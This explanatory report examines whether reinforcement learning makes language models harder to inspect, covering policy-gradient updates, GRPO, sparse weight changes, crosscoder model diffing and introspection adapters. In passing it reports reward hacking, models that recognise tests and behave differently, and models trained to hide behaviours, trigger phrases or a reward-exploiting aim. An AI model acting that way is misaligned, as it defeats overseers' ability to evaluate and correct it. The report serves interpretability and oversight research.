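# Why models trained by reinforcement learning can become harder to inspect, and what can be done about it

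## How reinforcement learning rewrites a network, and what it means to inspect the result

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed RL on board games and robots. Since 2024, AI companies have also relied on it to turn large language models into "reasoning models", which write out a long stretch of working before they answer.

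A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. RL changes the weights automatically, and nobody chooses or reads the individual changes. A developer might therefore understand a model less after another month of RL than before it.

In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. It then resumed the model's RL run for 21 more days on 224 graphics processors. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the extra training raised the model's score by more than 5 points on a mathematics competition and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. These scores measure only what the model does, so a researcher who had spent November studying the inside of the earlier version could not use them to judge whether her findings still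 applied.

The rest of this report uses four terms. The policy is the rule that determines what a system does next, given what it observes. Here the policy is the network itself, and its next action is to write one more token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The reward is the number that the scoring procedure produces. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including every token and action the model produced. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. A month of RL involves a very large number of rollouts between the starting and ending checkpoints.

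### Imitation and reward

Most of what a language model can do comes from imitation. In pretraining, the training program shows the network a huge amount of text and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller set of example answers. In both stages, every token has a target because a person or another model has already written the text.

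In RL, the model has no text to copy, so it writes its own attempt and the training program receives only a score for it. How far this moves the model away from human habits depends on where the reward comes from. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that the older recipe was pretraining followed by RL on human preferences, so nearly everything that shaped the weights was data that people had written or judged. Reasoning models are trained largely with outcome-based reward, which depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests.

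The Chinese company DeepSeek made this break on purpose. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RL. The researchers skipped SFT because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model was rewarded for correct final answers and for putting its working between the right markers. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run. The training never required the model to reason in familiar human ways, so a developer who inspects it can't count on finding such reasoning.

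### One update, worked through

The basic step of RL for language models is the policy-gradient update:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × advantage × gradient of log π(action | situation)

Here π(action | situation) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took. The gradient has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the log-probability of that action rises as the weight increases. The advantage measures how much better the action did than some baseline, often an average reward. The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

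The logarithm lets us write the gradient of expected reward as an average over the policy's own actions. The expected reward is the sum, over all actions, of π(action) × reward, so its gradient is the sum of reward × gradient of π. Since the gradient of π equals π × gradient of log π, this sum is the average of reward × gradient of log π over actions drawn from the policy. The program can therefore estimate the direction that raises expected reward by letting the model act and recording the rewards, without a theory of the task or the network.

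In the simplest case, a policy chooses between two actions, A and B. It has one adjustable number for each action, called a logit, and uses the softmax function to turn the two logits into probabilities. The probability of A is e^(logit of A) / (e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B)). Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.5. The policy picks A and receives a reward of 1. The baseline is 0, so the advantage is 1, and the learning rate is 0.1.

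For a softmax policy the gradient is simple: 1 − π(A) for the logit of the action taken, and −π(B) for the other. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, give the resulting rule, and the programming notebook *0208 Gradient Bandit* writes it out in a few lines of code. With the numbers above:

- logit of A: 0 + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05
- logit of B: 0 − 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.05
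- new probability of A: e^0.05 / (e^0.05 + e^−0.05) ≈ 0.525

One rewarded try has raised the probability of A from 0.500 to 0.525, and an update only makes this kind of adjustment. A reasoning model's remarkable abilities come from repeating it an enormous number of times, in a network that uses billions of weights to compute the logits.

DeepSeek used a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gets its baseline by comparing attempts at the same question. The model answered each question 16 times. The program subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success changes the weights more.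 If all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that question. Later variants have changed many details, but *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they still rely mainly on the final outcome.

Each attempt gets a single advantage, however long it is, so a sound step on line 3, a false start on line 40 and a lucky guess at the end all get the same value.

Two mechanisms limit the updates. Clipping removes the incentive to shift an attempt's probability very far in one go. A KL penalty, a term in the training objective, penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model. In this run, the KL penalty did little to keep the trained model close to the starting model, which people had already studied. Guo and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001, and every 400 steps they replaced the reference model with the latest policy. This happened about two dozen times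 over 10,400 steps, so the penalty mostly kept the model close to recent versions of itself.

Under the same settings, each step used 512 attempts (16 at each of 32 questions), or about 5.3 million over the run. Each attempt could be tens of thousands of tokens long. Reading them all at one a minute, without stopping, would take about ten years. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* reports that the network has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are used to produce any one token. An update can in principle change any of the weights, though a run may leave many unchanged.

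### What the reward leaves open

The reward determined that A should become more likely, but not how the network should compute that preference. This hardly matters in the two-logit example, since there is only one sensible way to do it. A network can do it in countless ways, and the gradient makes the largest changes to the weights that most affect the result at that moment. The formula doesn't account for whether a person could follow the new computation.

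In a toy model, the logit of A is the sum of two weighted inputs. One input is 1 when the algebra checks out, and the other is 1 when the answer is a small whole number. When both inputs are 1 on a rewarded attempt, the update raises both weights by the same amount. The model has now learned both a preference for correct algebra and a spurious preference for small whole numbers, and the two look identical until it gets a question where only one input is 1.

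Pretraining doesn't dictate a network's internal method either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write of neural networks in general that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". But outcome-based reward constrains a model less than imitation does, because it specifies only the final answer and not each token of the text leading to it. If the reward has a loophole, the model can exploit it to get a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues had seen this happen when a neural network did the scoring, and for reasoning tasks they used fixed rules instead.

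People were arguing about this long before language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, discussed checkers-playing machines built by IBM. Such a machine periodically calculated which weighting of its factors best matched the games it had won, then played on with the new weighting. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that this technique deprives the designer and operator of "an effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they make, but worried that this could happen long after the machine had finished its job, when criticism would no longer be useful.

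Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He insisted that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He thought a machine's apparent intentions were either the programmer's own or followed from rules the programmer had specified.

Samuel and Wiener barely disagree on the facts. Samuel was right that a person writes the update rule. Wiener was talking about what the rule has produced after running for a while, which no person writes. The checkers machine was also easier to inspect than DeepSeek's model, whose 671 billion weights have no labels. People had chosen the factors the checkers machine weighed, so a programmer could print the weights and see which factors had gained importance.

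### Five things to inspect

A developer who wants to know what training did to a model can look in five places.

Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights, so subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's gives the exact change training made between them. That change is hard to interpret because it is a list of billions of small numbers.

Activations are the numbers the network computes when it applies its weights to a particular input. Researchers can read them with tools such as probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect a single property, such as whether the input is in French, from the activations alone. The findings depend on which inputs the researchers thought to try.

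A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer or action, and is the only part of its inner workings that comes in words. Korbak and colleagues observe that outcome-based RL treats this text much as it treats activations. No one grades the text directly, and it changes only through its effect on the final answer. This is a large part of its value, because the text may contain things that training penalizes in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. However, the text is incomplete and may drift from ordinary language as training goes on.

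Behaviour means what the model does on tests and in use. It is the easiest thing to check and ultimately matters most. But Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical outputs through very different computations, one robust and the other brittle, and that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

Finally, the record of training (the rollouts, rewards, data, code and intermediate checkpoints) is evidence about how the model came to be as it is, and it is lost for good if the developer doesn't keep it. Ai2 publishes its data, code and checkpoints, which is unusual. In *Three seasons of RL*, a 2023 blog post, Gilbert and a co-author complained that the usual documentation for a model misses how an RL system changes over time, and that even readable learning curves were far from common.

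Activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time (a neuron is a single unit with a single activation) because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation across many neurons that stand for one recognisable thing, and often treat a feature as a direction in the space of all possible activations. The leading explanation for the mixed responses is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more features than it has dimensions. A flat plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions. Three directions can fit if they are spaced 120 degrees apart, but switching one feature fully on then produces a false reading of −0.5 on each of the others. These false readings do little harm if the features seldom occur together. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of almost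 perpendicular directions, so it can hold many more features with much less interference.

Sparse autoencoders build on this idea. They rewrite a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers have used them to extract millions of features from language models. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and that neurons can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. RL training starts from a network that is already very hard to read, so RL is responsible only for any further loss of readability.

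### Two different claims

The suspicion that RL makes models harder to inspect runs together two claims that need separate evidence.

The opacity claim is that a later checkpoint is harder to read in itself, so a fresh investigator with the same tools and time would learn less from it than from an earlier one. Korbak and colleagues raise the possibility that this could happen to written reasoning, because training with outcome-based rewards may no longer encourage text that people can follow, especially as companies put much more computing power into such training.

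The expiry claim is that what people learned about an earlier checkpoint no longer holds for the later one. Barez and colleagues make this point about models that keep learning after release. A safety evaluation of such a model describes an earlier snapshot, and its guarantees weaken as the weights change. The same reasoning applies to two checkpoints of an unreleased model.

Reinforcement learning could make an existing catalogue of a model's features useless without making the model harder to inspect, if developers could build a new catalogue as easily as the first. It could also leave every catalogued feature intact but add many new ones that are hard to tell apart, so the model would be harder to inspect even though the old catalogue was still accurate.

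Developers can test for expiry by applying a probe or finding from the early checkpoint to the late one without adjusting it. To test for opacity, they need to inspect both checkpoints from scratch and compare the results. If the old probe fails on the late checkpoint, that is evidence of expiry, but it is evidence of opacity only if a newly trained probe fails as well. Developers can fix expiry by repeating the inspection, which takes more work, but repeating it doesn't help if the model has become unreadable.

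Even a clear result on either test doesn't show whether RL is responsible. Any training changes a model, so isolating the effect of RL requires a comparison with a similar amount of SFT from the same starting point. Released models seldom allow this comparison. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was first fine-tuned on example reasoning, then trained with RL, then given more SFT and more RL. Its later checkpoints also write longer answers and solve harder problems than the pretrained network, and longer answers take more time to read even if every line is clear.

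## Which weights change, and whether the changes can be read

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of 10 public language models before and after their RL stage, which used seven different algorithms across the models. The paper counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged (86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero), compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT.

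The paper defines RL broadly. Four of its seven algorithms, including direct preference optimization (DPO), can learn from a fixed collection of better and worse answers, without new attempts by the model. But the models that learned from their own attempts show the same pattern, with 68.5% to 86% of weights unchanged.

Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports almost the same figures, with at least 70% of weights unchanged under RL and about 5% to 15% under SFT. This adds little evidence, because it covers many of the same models and repeats most of the earlier numbers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, provide a better check on a different set of models. They objected to the fixed cut-off because models usually store weights in a 16-bit format, in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows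 with the size of the number, so they counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical. By that count, RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%.

RL does change fewer weights than SFT, but the changes aren't always confined to a "small subnetwork". The two lowest RL figures, 38% and 36% of weights unchanged, came from an unusually long training run of more than 3,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues had seen one run level off at around 80% unchanged and suspected that longer training would have less and less effect. After a month of RL, a developer can't assume that most weights are unchanged.

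The changes also reach nearly every weight matrix, the grids of weights that turn one list of activations into the next. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance. They then retrained models from the start, freezing every weight that hadn't changed the first time. With DPO, 94% of the weights matched those of the model trained without freezing. With PRIME, an algorithm that uses rollouts, 90.5% matched, and the retrained model scored slightly higher on a set of mathematics problems (72.2% against 69.8%).

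Inspecting only the weights that changed is a less promising shortcut than it looks, partly because of why the other weights stayed the same.

### Why so few weights seem to change

Rounding largely determines which weights change. The usual 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant decimal digits, so a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its stored value changes. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate, one step moves it by about 0.000003, roughly 1/26 of the change needed.

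Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this step by step in five models. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, so the update rule computed a change for nearly all of them, but about 99% of the 16-bit values were identical afterwards. The training program keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which small changes add up, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction eventually changes in the 16-bit version too. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes updates that change nearly all of the 32-bit values but only about 1% of the 16-bit ones.

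*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the cleanest test. It repeated the same training entirely in 32-bit arithmetic, and the models performed identically even though their weight changes were not sparse at all. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate instead, and the sparsity largely disappeared. RL can therefore train a model without leaving most of its weights unchanged.

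The KL penalty makes almost no difference to how many weights change. Mukherjee and colleagues found 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it, and Miahi and Belilovsky used no penalty.

Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause is instead that RL trains a model on text it was already likely to write. They have good evidence for this. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues explain that training on the model's own text should keep the policy close to where it started, because RL makes some of the model's existing answers more likely and others less likely, whereas ordinary SFT pulls the model towards text from another source.

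These explanations are compatible, since training on the model's own samples requires only small adjustments and rounding then hides many of them. But some of the contrast between RL and SFT may come from the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT because higher ones make RL unstable, and comparisons of public checkpoints don't control for this difference.

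Separate RL runs change many of the same weights, and rounding doesn't explain why. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. The changed positions overlapped well above chance, often in visible stripes. They then scrambled the weights in selected layers of another model without changing its outputs. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. The location of the changes depends heavily on the starting model, so an inspector who maps them may learn more about pretraining than about what RL taught the model.

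### Sparse does not mean readable

In a model with 7 billion weights, 20% is 1.4 billion changed numbers. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the 14% that changed comes to about 94 billion.

A sparse change can also affect almost everything a matrix does. In a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the diagonal has only 4,000 entries, or 0.025% of the total, but each one acts on a different input, so changing all of them affects every input. Such a change has full rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. In contrast, a change to all 16 million entries has rank 1 if every row of the change is a multiple of the same row. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

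That figure is less informative than it sounds, because random noise also has nearly full rank, as Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and much smaller Ai2 model, 52% of the entries didn't change, and only 3% of the directions were stronger than rounding error alone could produce. Much of the "nearly full rank" in an update like this may therefore come from rounding when the weights are stored. In Altaf's own fine-tuning runs, the updates had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

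Inspection would be much easier if the strong directions accounted for the whole effect of training. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to this in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They kept only the strongest direction of the change in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the original model. This recovered about 99% of the improvement in reasoning. The direction also changed almost linearly during training, so they could predict its later state from early checkpoints. Neither result held for SFT.

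But a reasoning score measures only part of what changed. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, repeated the procedure and also tested safety, general knowledge and instruction-following. Without the weaker directions, four of the five models lost about 4 points on a safety benchmark. The fifth improved a lot, but its training had included SFT as well as RL. An inspector who studied only the strongest direction would have missed something that matters for safety. Even one direction per matrix is a lot to interpret, because Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, has 252 of these matrices, and each direction is a pair of lists with thousands of numbers.

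In another experiment by Altaf, the geometry of the weight update gave almost no clue to whether the model had learned the preferences. He trained a small model with DPO on real human-style preferences, then trained a second copy on the same data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first model picked the preferred answer in 65% of new cases, while the second was at chance. Yet the two updates had the same size and nearly the same shape, and their main directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on the real data. The experiment covered only one small model, and its preference learning was fairly weak.

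### Training a model to describe its own changes

A newer approach skips the numbers and gets the changed model to describe the change in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. They make thousands of copies of a base model and fine-tune each one on a different hidden topic, so they know the right description for every copy. They then train one adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each copy answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" The adapter minimises

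loss = −(1/n) × sum over the n copies of log P(correct description | question, copy + adapter)

where P is the probability that the copy gives to the correct description with the adapter attached. Every copy gets the same adapter and the same question, so the adapter can lower the loss only by drawing on whatever is different about each copy's weights.

On 100 new copies of Qwen3-4B, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5, against 1.21 for asking the model directly. This is impressive because each topic came up only after a secret trigger phrase that the question didn't contain. But an adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 on copies that had learned news stories instead. Adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to name the trigger itself got 0 out of 100 right in every model they tried. The method also did worse on Qwen3-4B when fine-tuning had changed all the weights, as RL often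 does, instead of adding a small adapter.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger models and more varied training examples, and their adapter generalised much better. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained not to disclose their hidden behaviours. An automated investigator found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool. A harder case was a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model (a network that scores answers) while hiding that aim. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 biases, up from 2, but it never reported the aim that connected them.

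In both studies, the researchers mostly tested for deliberately implanted behaviours. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models and measured whether each had become safer or riskier in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. They then trained an adapter to report these shifts and tested it on new models and new categories. It averaged 41.3 out of 100 across several accuracy measures, compared with 36.8 for a simple probe and 33.7 for always guessing the most common answer. The adapter does detect a real signal, but its reports are not accurate enough to be the basis for approving a model.

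The changes from a long RL run would be harder to read than those in any of these tests. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned their copies on example texts. Shenoy and colleagues mainly tested models trained with SFT, synthetic documents and preference methods such as DPO, and Yoshida and colleagues tested only models with small add-on adapters. RL can change many behaviours at once across the whole network, and it doesn't come with a list of correct descriptions to train on. The methods have also been weakest at identifying what a developer would most want to know after RL, such as what triggers a behaviour, what aim lies behind a set of behaviours, and which side effects nobody intended.

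### Expiry and opacity in the weights

The weight measurements give some reason to expect findings about a model's structure to stay valid longer under RL than under SFT. Zhu and colleagues found that the strongest directions in each weight matrix barely rotated under RL, but rotated much more under SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL also damaged a model's earlier skills less than SFT did. If RL leaves the main structure in place, earlier findings about it are more likely to remain true.

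But a small change in the weights can change the model a lot. In a toy experiment with an image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change predicted poorly how much the network forgot, while the change in its outputs on the new task predicted it very well. Altaf added random noise to a small language model, matching the size of the change from its post-training, and its score on school mathematics fell from 59.5% to about 5%, whereas the real change had turned the same model into a working assistant. So we can't tell from the percentage of unchanged weights whether an old probe still works.

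The weights provide almost no evidence about whether RL makes a model harder to inspect. RL doesn't change the number of weights or their arrangement, and nobody could read them directly before RL either. The difference between two checkpoints is hard to interpret, but that doesn't make the later checkpoint harder to interpret than the earlier one, because a researcher could ignore the difference and study the later model's activations from scratch.

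## Comparing a model's internal features before and after training

Researchers have a better chance of testing both claims with activations than with weights, because they can often work out what a pattern of activations represents. When programmers update a large program, they usually review only the lines that changed, called the diff. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) hoped to review the safety of neural networks in the same way, by focusing on what had changed since the last version checked. They call this model diffing and trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. AI companies already use it. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracked how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise when it was being tested during training, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong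 and Bricken, 2026).

### How a crosscoder works

Two separate sparse autoencoders, one for each version of a model, don't produce a diff. Each learns its own dictionary, so feature 2026 in one has no particular relation to feature 2026 in the other. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on several models at once, so that the models share one dictionary. With two models, it works like this:

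1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, usually a middle one, for every token.
2. Multiply each model's activations by a matrix of its own, add the results together and set negative values to zero. This encoding step gives one list of feature strengths for both models, and almost all of them are zero.
3. Rebuild each model's activations from that list with a separate decoder. A decoder holds one direction per feature and adds the directions up in proportion to the feature strengths.
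4. For each feature, compare the length of its direction in the two decoders.

The training program adjusts the encoder and decoders to minimise

loss = ‖a(base) − â(base)‖² + ‖a(tuned) − â(tuned)‖² + β × sum over features of f × (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖)

where a is a model's real activations, â is the rebuilt version, f is a feature's strength on this token, d is its direction in a decoder, and ‖ ‖ is length. The first two terms measure the rebuilding errors. The last term, with a weight of β, charges for every active feature and so keeps the list sparse. If a feature helps to rebuild only the tuned model, its direction in the base decoder costs something and achieves nothing, so training shrinks it towards zero.

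The normalised relative norm (NRN) turns this into a score for each feature:

NRN = ‖d(tuned)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(tuned)‖)

If a feature's direction has length 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model, its NRN is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, which means that the tuned model uses the feature more. A score of 0.5 means that both models use it equally, 1 means that only the tuned model uses it, and 0 means that only the base model does.

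Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it came from, using a dictionary of 1 million features. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features were specific to each model, less than 1% of the total, and most of these had no obvious meaning. A few thousand of the shared features pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The NRN compares only lengths, so it can't detect these differences in direction.

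### The same problems, by imitation and by reward

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of a kind that is seldom possible with released models. They trained two copies each of two open models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy of each model learned by SFT from correct worked solutions that a larger model had written. The other learned by RL, using GRPO with no KL penalty. It made eight attempts at each problem and received an outcome-based reward.

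Both methods improved mathematics scores, but SFT did more damage to other skills. The 4-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics test rose from 26.0% to 68.4% after SFT and to 77.0% after RL. The 7-billion-weight model's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after RL.

The crosscoder results were consistent with this. Most features had an NRN near 0.5 under either method. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, and a fair number near 0, which the tuned model had largely stopped using. RL produced very few features at either extreme. A single crosscoder covering the base, SFT and RL models showed the same contrast, and so did repeating the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL runs, which may explain part of the difference, as it may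 in the weight comparisons.

To see how the features developed, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run, trained a separate crosscoder to compare each checkpoint with the base model, and listed the 50 features with the highest NRN. Under SFT, many of the early top 50 features stayed on the list. Under RL, neighbouring checkpoints shared almost no top features until near the end. They concluded that RL makes restrained changes that continually evolve.

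The evidence for "restrained" is stronger than the evidence for "continually evolving". The comparison uses five separately trained crosscoders, and Shi and colleagues warn that features from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond. The high overlap under SFT suggests the feature numbering did carry over to some extent. But since almost all the features in the RL model have an NRN near 0.5, its top 50 probably includes many near-ties, which a little noise in fitting could reshuffle. A cleaner test would fit one crosscoder to all the checkpoints together, as *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) did with snapshots from pretraining.

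### Switching features off and on

Shi and colleagues also tried to find the features that let a model trained only on mathematics do better on other subjects. They collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were much stronger in the RL model at the final token. They kept the features that stood out on all five non-mathematical tests, which left 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one.

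Shi and colleagues then set these features to zero in the RL models, and to a fixed high value in the base models. The table shows the change in the percentage of these questions that each model answered correctly. They hadn't used the last two tests to choose the features.

| Test | 4B RL model, features off | 4B base model, features amplified | 7B RL model, features off | 7B base model, features amplified |
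|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues infer that the base models already had the knowledge they needed, and that RL strengthened a small set of features that use it. If they are right, inspection would be much easier, because a developer could start with a few dozen features instead of the whole model.

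However, the choice of questions makes the results look stronger than they are. The RL model starts with all of these questions right and the base model with all of them wrong, so any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. If amplifying the features made the base model guess at random, it would get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The gains on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are higher than that. But the gains on LogiQA and PIQA, the only two unseen tasks tested, are no higher than guessing would give. LogiQA has four options per question, and PIQA has two, so its gains are well below the 50% expected from guessing. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would have been a useful control, but Shi and colleagues don't report one.

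### Shared features that look new

The sparsity penalty in these crosscoders can make a feature look exclusive to the tuned model when both models have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a concept adds 3 units to the tuned model's activations and 1 unit to the base model's. Let the feature's strength be 1 and β be 2, the value Shi and colleagues used. The best decoder length d minimises (3 − d)² + 2d for the tuned model, which gives d = 2, and (1 − d)² + 2d for the base model, which gives d = 0. The NRN is now 1 instead of 0.75, so the concept appears to be new.

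The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two exclusive ones. For a shared feature with strength 2 and directions of length 1, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by β. For two separate copies, one for each model, it is also 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, so the loss does not favour the correct description, a single shared feature.

Minder and colleagues tested for both faults when they compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version. For each feature that looked exclusive to the chat model, they calculated what multiple of it best fitted the base model's activations. That multiple should be close to zero if the feature is new. Most of the 3,176 features failed this kind of test.

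Their remedy was the BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the average number of active features per token instead of penalizing length. Two copies of a feature take up twice as much of that limit as one shared feature, so training favors the shared one. This removed most of the false discoveries. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in models that other researchers had tuned with RL.

Shi and colleagues used the older penalty, so some of the "new" features they found after SFT may be old features that SFT made stronger. These faults cast less doubt on their finding that RL adds few features, because they make old features look new and would have raised the RL count.

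### A check with a newer crosscoder

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applied BatchTopK crosscoders to on-policy distillation, a kind of training related to RL. The student model writes its own attempts, as in RL, but a stronger teacher model scores every token instead of only the final answer. The student had 1.5 billion weights. One of its teachers was a copy of the same model that other researchers had already trained with RL, so the crosscoder also compared a model directly with its RL-tuned version.

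Neither the RL-tuned teacher nor the distilled student accounted for more than half of the total decoder length in any of the dictionary's 32,768 features. Yet the student's average score on three mathematics competitions had risen from 41.6% to 56.6% after distillation, compared with 60.5% for the teacher. Large gains in ability evidently don't require many new features, at least not ones this method can find.

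Yu and colleagues also wanted to know how often each model used the features. This is hard because a crosscoder produces a single list of feature strengths for all its models. Feeding in only one model's activations works poorly when the models are very similar, because training then fixes the sum of their two encoding matrices but leaves the difference close to its random starting values. Yu and colleagues instead put the same checkpoint's activations into both student inputs, which cancels the random part. The lists of active features from the two methods overlapped by only about a third. Shi and colleagues chose their 50 and 16 features by encoding each model separately, which is another reason to be cautious about those features.

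Over 3 million tokens of text, distillation caused no regularly used feature to appear or disappear. After distillation from the RL-tuned teacher, 98.2% of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. The largest changes often involved words that mark a change of course in a chain of thought. Compared with the original student, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often in the distilled student and 34% less often in the teacher, while a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often in the distilled student and 52% more often in the teacher.

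This supports the claim that RL makes limited changes, but complicates the contrast with SFT. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues gave a student a short round of SFT on 704 of its teacher's solutions before distillation, and this added no features either. The round was far smaller than the SFT in Shi and colleagues' study, and it trained only a small adapter. Still, it shows that SFT doesn't always add many new features. The result may depend on the amount of data, the source of the text and the choice of crosscoder.

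Yu and colleagues included the kind of control that Shi and colleagues lacked. They took the changes that SFT had made to feature strengths and added them to the activations of a student that had skipped SFT, which raised its accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%. When they assigned the same changes to the wrong features, accuracy was only 15.9%. Modest changes in how strongly a model uses its existing features can therefore affect what it does.

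### Changes a crosscoder can miss

The newer crosscoders have the opposite bias. Training favours shared features over exclusive ones because a feature that helps to rebuild both models reduces the loss twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken demonstrated this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their crosscoders learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. A version with some features reserved for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false alarms. They consider this acceptable for safety work, where missing a real change is worse than checking a false one.

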